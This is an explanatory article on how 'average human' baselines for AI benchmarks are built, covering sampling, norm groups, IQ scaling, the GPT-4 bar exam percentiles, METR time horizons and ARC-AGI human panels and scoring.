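# The "average human" as a benchmark for AI, and cultural bias in standardised tests

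## What does it mean to say an AI matches the average human?

To compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system with the "average human", researchers give the system and a group of people the same or similar tasks, then report whether the system scored above or below the people's average. The people's performance is called the human baseline. Developers cite such baselines as evidence of progress, and policymakers use them to think about risk and automation. Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at a human standard, also depend on a human baseline.

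A typical claim, such as "this AI beats the average human", leaves five things unstated. The first is the reference population, meaning everyone the average describes, such as a country's adults or everyone alive. The others are how the researchers sampled that population, the tasks, the conditions under which people and machine worked on them (time limits, instructions, tools), and the statistic that turned many people's scores into one number. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) concludes that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the sample. It also criticises AI researchers because they tend to test convenience samples, which are made up of whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators and online workers.

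The claim that an AI matches the average human leaves out who the humans were and what they were asked to do. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words as different from one another in meaning as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words, estimates how far apart each pair is in meaning, and averages the distances. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above the human mean, and Google's GeminiPro did not differ significantly from it. The people were volunteers who had heard of the study through news articles, social media or word of mouth and visited the task's website. The researchers balanced the sample by sex and age group, but everyone in it came from five English-speaking countries, including 79,832 from the United States.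 The "average human" here is therefore an English-speaking adult willing to visit a website about creativity, and the task is one short list of words. The study also tested haikus and film synopses, and there the human texts scored higher than the models' on a related measure, though the people who wrote them were probably more practised writers than the volunteers.

*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the same task with a different human average, a mean score of 80.86 among 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions. Its formula also covers all 45 pairs among the ten words, while the formula of Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues covers the 21 pairs among seven. An AI that produced the same ten words for both studies could get two different scores, and would be compared with a different average in each. The two baselines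 describe different people under different scoring rules, so neither is wrong, and a headline could call either one "the average human".

### Mean, median and percentile

The mean is the sum of everyone's scores divided by the number of people. The median is the middle score, with half the people above it and half below. If five people score 20, 30, 35, 40 and 95, their mean is 44 and their median is 35, because the one very high score raises the mean but not the median. A machine that scores 42 is below the mean but above the median, and it scores higher than four of the five people.

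A percentile gives the share of a stated group that scores below a given result, which neither kind of average can show. In the forum post *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault ask whether a model that scores 20% better than the average person is at the 60th percentile or above geniuses. The answer depends on how widely people's scores spread, which is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. Suppose the mean is 50, the model scores 60, and people's scores follow a bell curve. The model is at about the 69th percentile if the standard deviation is 20, and above the 99th if it is 4.

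In the creativity study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4's mean score was higher than 72% of the human scores when it was run at the setting that made its word choice most random. Yet none of the models tested, which were released up to June 2025, exceeded the mean of the top half of the people. A model can score above the average person but below the average of the top half on the same test, because on a bell curve the mean of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile.

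### How a standardised test gets its average

Psychologists faced these problems long before anyone tested a language model, and the standardised test is their main answer. *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (Institute of Medicine, 2015) describes how developers build one. They write the questions and fix the procedure, so that everyone takes the test in a quiet room, with the same materials and with instructions the examiner reads from a script. Then they give the test to a norm group, whose results define an average score. For intelligence tests in the United States, developers often match this group to the census by race and ethnicity, parental education, socioeconomic status and region. Finally, they convert raw scores, such as the number of correct answers, into scores that show where a person stands relative to the norm group.

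For IQ, the conversion in its simplest form is:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − norm group's mean) ÷ norm group's standard deviation

Anyone whose raw score equals the norm group's mean gets an IQ of 100, because the fraction in the formula is then zero. This would also be true if the norm group consisted of professors or eight-year-olds. The average IQ of 100 is therefore a result of the formula, not a discovery about people, and it is guaranteed only for the norm group.

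The same answers can therefore produce different IQs. Pearson, which publishes the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), a standard IQ test for adults, gives a hypothetical example in *Differences in Canadian and U.S. norms using the WAIS-IV* (2014). A person has a raw score of 14, and the mean is 20 in both countries, but the standard deviation is 2 in Canada and 3 in the United States. The person is three standard deviations below the mean on Canadian norms, which gives an IQ of 55, and two below it on American norms, which gives an IQ of 70. Real differences are smaller, but Pearson cites a study of 432 students in which 17% had an IQ of 85 or less on the American norms and 40% did on the Canadian ones.

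Ontiveros and Gasquoine (2024), in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale*, gave 60 bilingual Mexican Americans in Texas both the American and the Mexican versions of the test, usually within about a week. Average IQ is 100 on both versions, but the participants' mean was 7 or 8 points higher on the Mexican one, or about half a standard deviation. Part of the test consisted of visual puzzles with the same items in both versions. Participants did these only once, and the researchers converted their raw scores with each country's norms. The Mexican norms again produced higher scores, and for this part the difference could only come from the people in the norm groups. Around the time of the Mexican norming, adults averaged 9 years of schooling in Mexico and 13 in the United States, so the same performance ranked higher among Mexicans.

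One cannot turn a Mexican IQ into an American one simply by subtracting the 7 or 8 points. Among participants who had finished at least high school in the United States, 83% scored at least as high on the American version as on the Mexican one. Some of the questions also differ. For example, the American version has a question about the president during the Civil War, where the Mexican version has one about the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

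### Rank, criterion and ability

IQ is a norm-referenced score, which means it gives a person's rank among other people. A criterion-referenced score compares performance with a fixed standard. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a driving test, which people pass or fail without learning how they rank among the nation's drivers.

"Beats the average human" is a norm-referenced claim, so it can become true or false because the people change, even if the AI does not. "Passes the bar examination" is a criterion-referenced claim about what a system can do, and it stays true whoever else sits the exam. Reporting only criteria would avoid this dependence on other people, but criteria from different fields have no common unit, a difficulty Romero and colleagues discuss. One can measure short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers a person can repeat, and grade self-monitoring with a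 rubric, but no arithmetic shows whether six numbers is better than rubric level 2. Ranking both against the same people provides a shared scale, though the results then depend on which people are chosen.

Both kinds of score are evidence about something else. A test-taker's latent ability is the unobserved quality, such as skill at reasoning, that the score is meant to indicate. For most of the twentieth century psychologists treated an observed score as a true score plus random error, so that a tired or lucky candidate might land some way from the right value. A later approach, item response theory, models each answer separately. In its simplest version the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability, *a*, and the question's difficulty, *d*:

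chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

When a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, their chance of answering correctly is 50%. If the question is one unit easier, the chance rises to about 73%. A test made up of these easier questions would raise the person's expected score from 50 to about 73 out of 100 without changing their ability. Inferring ability from a score also requires measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same chance of each score whatever group they belong to.

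Time limits also complicate the inference. The Institute of Medicine describes a purely speeded test as one on which everyone could answer every question correctly given enough time. A machine that answers in seconds will beat nearly everyone on such a test, but its higher score will reflect only its speed.

### One AI score against four averages

In an invented example, an AI system scores 60 out of 100 on a reasoning test. Researchers then give the test to four groups of people, and in each group the scores follow a bell curve.

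| People tested (invented data) | Mean | Standard deviation | Is the AI above the mean? | AI's percentile in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University graduates | 72 | 12 | No | 16th |
| Online workers | 64 | 16 | No | 40th |
| One country's adults | 54 | 20 | Yes | 62nd |
| The world's adults | 40 | 20 | Yes | 84th |

The AI's score comes from a single set of answers, but it is below the human average in the first two rows and above it in the last two. Which row is the right comparison depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether the system could do a graduate's work would need to compare it with graduates. Supporting a claim about humanity would require a comparison with the world's adults, who are the hardest group to test.

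The table also shows why the sample must be distinguished from the reference population. If the researchers wanted to describe the country's adults but tested online workers because they were quicker to recruit, they would report that the AI's 60 is below a national average of 64, when the actual average is 54. A larger sample of online workers would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong mean. Test conditions can also reverse the result. If the country's adults had 20 minutes for the test and would have averaged 62 with an hour, the AI would outscore them only under the shorter time limit. A different mix of questions could change every mean in the table, as well as the AI's score.

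Test developers are supposed to disclose all this. The course slides *Norms and Standardized Scores* quote the profession's testing standards. Under these, norms should refer to "clearly described populations", and a report should specify the sampling procedure, participation rates, any weighting and the dates of testing. Similar rules are beginning to appear for AI. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers, a company that uses a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, how much time they had, and any important differences between their test and the AI's.

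Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) go further in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, and propose a specific baseline. They would test a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. They would then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They require this education because, they argue, real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through formal education. They state this choice openly, so readers can dispute it. Excluding adults who left school early would raise the bar considerably in much of the world. They also don't specify which country's demographics the sample should match, or whether it should match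 the whole world's.

### Human-level and human-like

An AI can match people's scores without resembling people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call a system human-level when it equals or exceeds human accuracy on a task, and human-like when it behaves as people do, making the mistakes they make, being unsure where they are unsure, and varying in its answers as a population does. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use can be human-level without being human-like, and the reverse can be true of a program that scores lower than people but errs in the same places.

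Performing above human level and answering like a human can even conflict. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine AI benchmarks on matters such as irony, moral judgement and social situations, and put them to 117 people recruited online. On average, the people agreed with the benchmarks' official answers 69.7% of the time. When asked to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An AI that reproduced every official answer would beat the average human on that task by disagreeing with most human judgements. Claims that an AI matches or beats the average human are claims about level, so their truth depends on how the scores compare.

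## Which people make up the human baselines now in use?

The human baseline in an AI evaluation has variously been one graduate student, thousands of online workers, or everyone who took a state's bar exam in a given month. Each can represent some population, but rarely the average person.

### Researchers, students and friends

The best-known human baseline in image recognition came mostly from one man. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers used in the 2010s to compare programs. Each program had five guesses to place a photograph in the correct one of 1,000 categories. In 2014 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, took the same test. He practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more, and got 5.1% of them wrong. A second person practised on 100, labelled 258, and got 12% wrong. In February 2015 a team at Microsoft announced that its program had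 surpassed human-level performance, with an error rate of 4.94%. If the second person had supplied the baseline, Google's 2014 program, with an error rate of 6.7%, would already have passed it.

More than 100 of the categories were breeds of dog, so a good score required specialised knowledge as well as eyesight. Karpathy's result is that of a motivated researcher who had studied the categories. Most people can't name 100 breeds of dog, so they would presumably have done worse.

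Students' scores also vary widely. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions, and gave a few university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand. One student who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and another, who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved 90%. A program that solved 60% would have been above or below "human level" depending on which student was used as the baseline.

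The human baseline for *PICon* (2026), a test of whether AI systems playing a character answer consistently, consists of 63 people found by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. Most were in their 20s to 40s, and the sample leaned towards South Koreans. The researchers recruited in five waves and stopped when a new wave no longer changed the averages noticeably. This suggests that more people from the same social circles would score about the same, but it doesn't show how anyone else would score. The researchers acknowledge that their method limits how representative the baseline is.

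### Online workers and disputed answers

Many language benchmarks take their human scores from people paid to do small tasks online. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had produced these scores for tests of natural language understanding (NLU). One of the tests was SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks. The best programs of the time outscored humans on six of the tasks, and humans ranked eighth overall.

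For six of the ten tasks, SuperGLUE's creators hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Only workers who scored at or above the median in a practice round went on to the real test. Five of them answered each question, and the majority's answer counted as the human one. The workers answered only 100 questions per task, while the programs answered the full test. On one task, a set of yes-or-no questions, humans scored 89% and the best program 92.4%. But a score of 89% on 100 randomly chosen questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so the program's lead could be due to chance.

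A sample recruited from websites that pay people to do online tasks can represent the English speakers who do those tasks, or the more accurate half of them. It doesn't represent a country's adults, because people who never use these websites couldn't be selected, and it doesn't represent experts either.

Declerck and colleagues also found mistakes in the official answers. According to one SuperGLUE passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A person who reads the passage carefully will lose the mark, but a program may gain it by picking up accidental patterns that link the training examples to the test.

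Ying and colleagues tested 117 people on questions about social life from nine benchmarks and found that they often disagreed with the official answers. The participants were recruited on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and gave 2,685 responses to 270 questions, or about ten per question. They answered by moving a slider between two extremes, such as "not ironic" and "ironic", and rated their confidence on a second slider. When a question had several options, each had its own slider, and the highest-rated option counted as the person's answer.

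Participants' agreement with the official answers averaged 69.7% but varied widely by type of question. It was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%, and on questions about what a character believes, at 82%. It was 72% or 73% on moral permissibility, irony, dark humour and reasoning about fantasy worlds, and 68% on everyday social situations. It fell to 53% on questions about ambiguous stories, which had four options each, and was lowest, at 45%, on supportive and unsupportive remarks.

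The participants' 45% on that last task was better than guessing. Ying and colleagues describe it as worse because they take chance to be 50%, but the task had three possible answers (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so chance is 33% by the paper's own rule of dividing one by the number of options. The participants' agreement was still low, perhaps partly because of the slider. Any rating from 34 to 66 counted as "neutral", even if the same person would have picked "supportive" from a list. But the slider can't explain why participants gave the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness, when the official answer is "unsupportive".

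A disputed answer key changes what a human score means. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on ten. Someone who answers every question correctly scores 90, while a program that has learned the key writers' habits can score 100. The program appears superhuman because ten correct human answers are marked wrong. Other questions may have no correct answer. If 70% of people find a remark ironic and 30% don't, the average human score on that question is 70% or 30%, depending on which answer is in the key. Participants couldn't raise that score by trying harder, because it measures how far they agree with the benchmark's authors.

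For subjective questions like these, Ying and colleagues propose comparing an AI's answers with the whole spread of human answers. They don't extend this to subjects such as theorem proving, where an answer can be correct regardless of what people think. Their own sample is too narrow to establish what people in general find ironic or supportive, and they note that platforms such as Prolific may introduce sampling biases.

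### Exam candidates: GPT-4 and the bar

Professional exams provide a ready-made baseline in the recorded scores of real candidates, who had prepared and had careers at stake. But the candidates differ from one sitting to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400, and the percentile was based on people who took the exam in Illinois in February 2019.

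Illinois holds the bar exam in February and July. Most people who take it in February have already failed in July, as the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* explains, and people who retake the exam tend to score lower than first-timers. The February candidates were therefore an unusually weak norm group. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared GPT-4's performance with that of three other groups.

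| Norm group | Who is in it | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | Mostly people who had failed in July | About 90th | Not given |
| July candidates in Illinois | Mostly people sitting the exam for the first time | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | New candidates only, estimated from official data | About 62nd | About 42nd |
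| Candidates who passed | People who qualified as lawyers | About 48th | About 15th |

The percentile falls from row to row because each row compares the same GPT-4 answers with a stronger group of people. Suppose GPT-4 beats 62 of 100 first-time candidates, and 27 of the 100 fail, all with scores below GPT-4's. Removing those 27 leaves 73 people, of whom GPT-4 beats 35, or 48%, so its percentile drops by 14 points.

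Martínez's figures for the last two groups are estimates based on statistical assumptions. An earlier version of his paper gave the 68th and 63rd percentiles, while the published version gives the 69th and 62nd. The researchers who first calculated GPT-4's percentile rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their percentile was roughly right for the people they used, but they were wrong to let "test-takers" suggest a typical candidate. Martínez thinks the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. None of the four groups can represent adults in general, few of whom have studied law. GPT-4's score of 297 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam, whichever group it is compared with.

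### Paid professionals

As models improved, researchers began comparing them with people who do the work for a living. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, published one such comparison in October 2026. According to *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked through four scenarios based on closing a company's books at the end of a month. In each scenario, they had to find the right numbers in that company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

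The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. OpenAI's o3 had already exceeded the accountants' average in spring 2025.

Twelve people are too few to estimate an average precisely. If their scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way, so the average for all similar accountants could easily be 25% or 50%. Beating the best of the 12 also doesn't mean beating the best accountants. If one accountant in 20 could get a perfect score, a random group of 12 would include none of them 54% of the time.

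The tasks also favoured AI. Mercor simplified them from a benchmark its experts had designed to defeat AI models. The tasks contained traps that compounded, so overlooking one number could produce a very low score. The people who wrote them expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Participants had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company, and the study didn't cover dealing with clients. Barton lists these limits and concludes that the results don't mean accountants are replaceable.

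Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *APEX Benchmarks* presents a range of AI tests that the company builds with its own experts and outside partners. Barton argues that good benchmarks now need many experts working together for tens of hours, which is the kind of work Mercor sells. This interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to want another group to repeat the study with more accountants and ordinary tasks.

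METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by having professionals attempt it and estimating from their times how long an expert needs. It then works out the length of task that an AI completes half the time, which is the AI's "time horizon". In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people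 at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's testers are far from average. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. An average adult couldn't do most of these tasks in any amount of time, so there would be no human time to measure the AI against.

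A baseline drawn from professionals may not reflect their usual work. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, re-examined a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with physicians, in which evaluators rated 78% of the chatbot's answers as good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. The physicians were answering strangers' questions on the internet forum Reddit. Their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT, and one reads in full, "The answer simply is no.." These replies can represent the answers people get on Reddit, but not what a doctor tells a patient in a consultation. Collins also argues that people tend to compare AI with an ideal doctor, when real doctors vary a great deal.

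### Pay, time, attempts and tools

The same people can produce different baselines under different conditions. Pay on the SuperGLUE tasks ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the lowest rate, paid for a reading task, may help explain why programs beat workers on that task by a wide margin. This is plausible but unproven, because the tasks differed in other ways too. On SQuAD, another reading test, the instructions advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each, and a baseline collected at that speed measures how well people read when rushed.

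People find it harder to stay motivated on long tasks. According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its testers' success rates because the testers had little incentive to finish the longest tasks. Someone who gives up after six hours may lack the skill, or may have decided that the pay isn't worth another six hours of work.

How researchers count such failures affects the result. For most tasks, METR estimates the task's length from successful attempts only, using the geometric mean, a kind of average that very long times affect less. If one tester finishes in one hour, another in four, and a third gives up after eight, METR counts the task as two hours long because it excludes the third attempt. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures with failed attempts included, and the AI models'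 time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Differences between testers matter even more, since an error as large as the typical spread between them would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The testers' times are therefore stronger evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how it compares with people today.

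Extra attempts also raise scores. Someone with a 40% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try has a 64% chance of solving it in two. Human testers on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-2, which allows two attempts per puzzle, therefore need as many attempts as the AI.

Tools can include AI. According to the forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons*, METR let the people who tried one of its sets of research tasks use language models. This help makes people faster, so the tasks count as shorter and the AI models' time horizons fall. The baseline then describes a person with an AI assistant. This may be the right comparison for an employer whose staff all have one, but it doesn't measure unaided human ability.

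Baselines stay small partly because better conditions cost money. If two specialists each attempted 50 tasks that take 32 hours, the work would take 3,200 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another forum post, estimates the cost at over a million dollars.

### Participants who use AI in secret

Online workers may also use AI without permission. In a survey that Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero published in 2025, 34% of participants on an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The same year, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took online surveys and passed 99.8% of the standard checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents.

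The effect on a baseline is easy to calculate. If a share *c* of participants copy their answers from an AI that scores *m*, and everyone else scores *h* on average, then:

measured human average = (1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *m*

Suppose unaided people average 50 out of 100, the AI they copy from scores 90, and 34% of them copy. The measured average would be 63.6. A new model that scores 60 would fall short of this "human" baseline, although it beats unaided people by ten points. On subjective questions, copying makes AI answers look more human-like, because some of the "human" answers came from an AI. Not everyone who has used AI in a survey will use it on every test, so the 34% figure shows that copying is a risk but doesn't estimate how common it is in any particular baseline. Supervised testing in person avoids most of the problem, but it costs more and reaches fewer people.

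### When a narrow sample is enough

A narrow human sample is adequate if the claim is equally narrow. Testing whether an AI can do an accountant's month-end work, for example, doesn't require a sample of the world's adults. METR limits the claims about its own results in this way. It states that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's day of work, and that the figures mainly concern software tasks with clear criteria for success.

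The sample must still represent the narrow group. Twelve accountants hired by one company are not a random sample of accountants, and under *STREAM (ChemBio)* a developer should disclose any feature of its recruitment that was likely to bias the sample. The sample hardly matters when an AI gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on Mercor's tasks, so if the answer key is correct, a better sample could shrink the AI's lead but not reverse it.

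The tasks and conditions still limit what such a lead means, and headlines tend to omit these limits. Barton's finding concerns "medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks", done alone and without knowledge of the company, but the article's headline is that AI "now outperforms junior accountants".

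## How does the choice of statistic change who wins?

After testing suitable people, researchers must still reduce many results to one number. They can report how well the average person did or whether anyone succeeded at all, and an AI system may beat the first measure but not the second. The ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks are a useful example because their makers have published enough human data to calculate both.

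François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words and require no specialised knowledge, though they could still be culturally biased.

### Solved by someone, or by the average person

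ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmarks, listed two human scores for each version when it launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel (at least two people) | 98% | 100% |
| Human panel (average) | 64.2% | 60% |
| OpenAI's o3-preview, low setting | 75.7% | About 4% |

On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview scored 11 points above the average human and 22 points below the human panel, so a journalist could have used the same table to report that it beat humans or that it lost to them. The gaps are approximate because the people and the program didn't all work on the same set of puzzles.

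The 98% and the 100% in the top row also mean different things. The 98% is one person's score. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), reports that two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. The 100% isn't any one person's score, and results from how the foundation selected puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. The 407 people who tested puzzles for it tried about 33 of the 1,848 test grids each. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average, and that the foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. The score therefore had to be 100%, much as the average IQ has to be 100.

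The rule was also more lenient than the scoring of AI systems. About a third of the puzzles had more than one test grid, and a puzzle passed if two people each solved at least one of its grids. A program that solves one of two grids gets half marks under the metric in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

A short calculation shows how hard a puzzle can be and still pass. Suppose ten people try it, and each has the same chance *p* of solving it. Then:

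chance that at least two solve it = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹

| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

A puzzle that only one person in ten can solve still has about a one in four chance of being counted as solvable by humans. If exactly two out of ten people solved each puzzle in a benchmark, the panel would score 100% and the average person would score 20%.

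Other human data show the same gap. In 2024 LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 online workers on ARC-AGI-1, with about ten workers per puzzle. The workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, but 99% of those puzzles were solved by at least one worker. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 analogy puzzles, reports that people averaged 69%, while 96% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people. The benchmark still includes the eight puzzles that failed this two-person test, because whether a puzzle passes can depend on who happens to try it. One of the eight involved Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and only one of the six people who tried that puzzle knew the law.

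Pooling results raises machines' scores as well. The best program in a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1 solved 20% of the private puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues report that 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one program. A fair comparison with a human panel would therefore use a panel of programs.

ARC Prize counts this way because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and looks for tasks that people can do and machines can't. If two people solve a puzzle independently, that is good evidence that it isn't broken or impossible. It is little evidence of how the average person would do, though readers could easily assume otherwise from the label "human score".

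### How the average tester did on ARC-AGI-2

Even the average depends on which puzzles are included and how the results are averaged. Chollet and colleagues report that testers solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including those from puzzles that the foundation later dropped. For the finished benchmark, they report a success rate of 66% across all attempts and 75% when they average the puzzles' success rates. The last two figures can differ because puzzles had different numbers of testers. Suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while eight try another and four solve it. Six of the ten attempts succeed, which is 60%, but the average of the two puzzles' success rates is 75%.

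None of these figures is specific to the semi-private set, the 120 unpublished puzzles on which ARC Prize scores commercial AI models. A chart in the report by Chollet and colleagues implies that an average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in this set. That is 53% if nine people tried each puzzle, or 48% if ten did. These percentages are rough because nine or ten is the average number of people who tried each puzzle across all the puzzles tested.

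AI systems passed this estimate at the end of 2025. ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%, according to the website There's An AI For That. Newer models passed the other averages one by one.

| Human figure | What it describes | A system that exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| 53% or less | Average tester on the semi-private set (estimate) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%, December 2025 |
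| 66% | All attempts on the finished benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6, 69.2%, February 2026 |
| 75% | Average success rate per puzzle | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1%, February 2026 |
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved | Not GPT-5.5, at 85% in April 2026 |

For months, AI systems scored above the average tester but well below the listed human score. The 75% figure is probably too high to compare them with, because the finished benchmark includes a large set of easier training puzzles.

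The 53% may in turn be too low a measure of what the testers could do. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle solved, on top of a fee of $115 to $150, so they had a financial reason to skip hard puzzles and look for easier ones. Any puzzle they viewed for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. In later tests with similar pay, ARC Prize found that a few people rushed through the tasks and abandoned the hard ones.

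### "Humans score 100%" on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. Players see a grid of coloured cells and a few available actions, and have to discover the rules and the goal as they play through increasingly difficult levels. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%.

The humans were members of the public whom ARC Prize tested in San Francisco. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people played each game, once each, for up to 30 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, so the 100% again comes from the selection rule.

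ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* includes a table of results for the 25 public games. Adding up its columns gives 145 completed games in 342 plays, or an average of 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but giving every game equal weight only raises the average to 45%. All ten people who played the easiest game completed it, compared with two of the 14 who played the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players reached the end.

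The success rate on the other 110 games is probably lower, because the makers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately chose easier games for the public set. ARC Prize reports a human score of 100% in its headline, but accurately explains further down the page that at least two of about ten people beat each game, and "typically five or more" did.

### The scoring formula and its baseline

The AI's score measures speed as well as success. For each level that the AI completes:

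level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's number of actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human baseline is also a number of actions. If it is 10 and the AI takes 10, the level score is 100%. If the AI takes 20, the score is 25%, and if it takes 100, the score is 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can reason for as long as it likes between them. (An equation in the technical paper squares the maximum too, which would make it 1.32, but the paper's text and the scoring documentation both give 1.15.)

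A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average of all game scores.

In a five-level game the weights add up to 15. An AI that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and fails the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. An AI that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each scores 25%. Only the second AI solved the game by the standard that ARC Prize applied to people when it selected the games.

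The designers squared the ratio to penalise programs that find a solution by trying everything. Without squaring, a program that took twice as many actions as the baseline would still score 50%, which they considered too generous. Critics reply that the formula would also penalise people. A tester who completed every level with 50% more actions than the baseline would score 44%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* makes the same point more mildly, saying humans and machines "aren't measured on the same scale".

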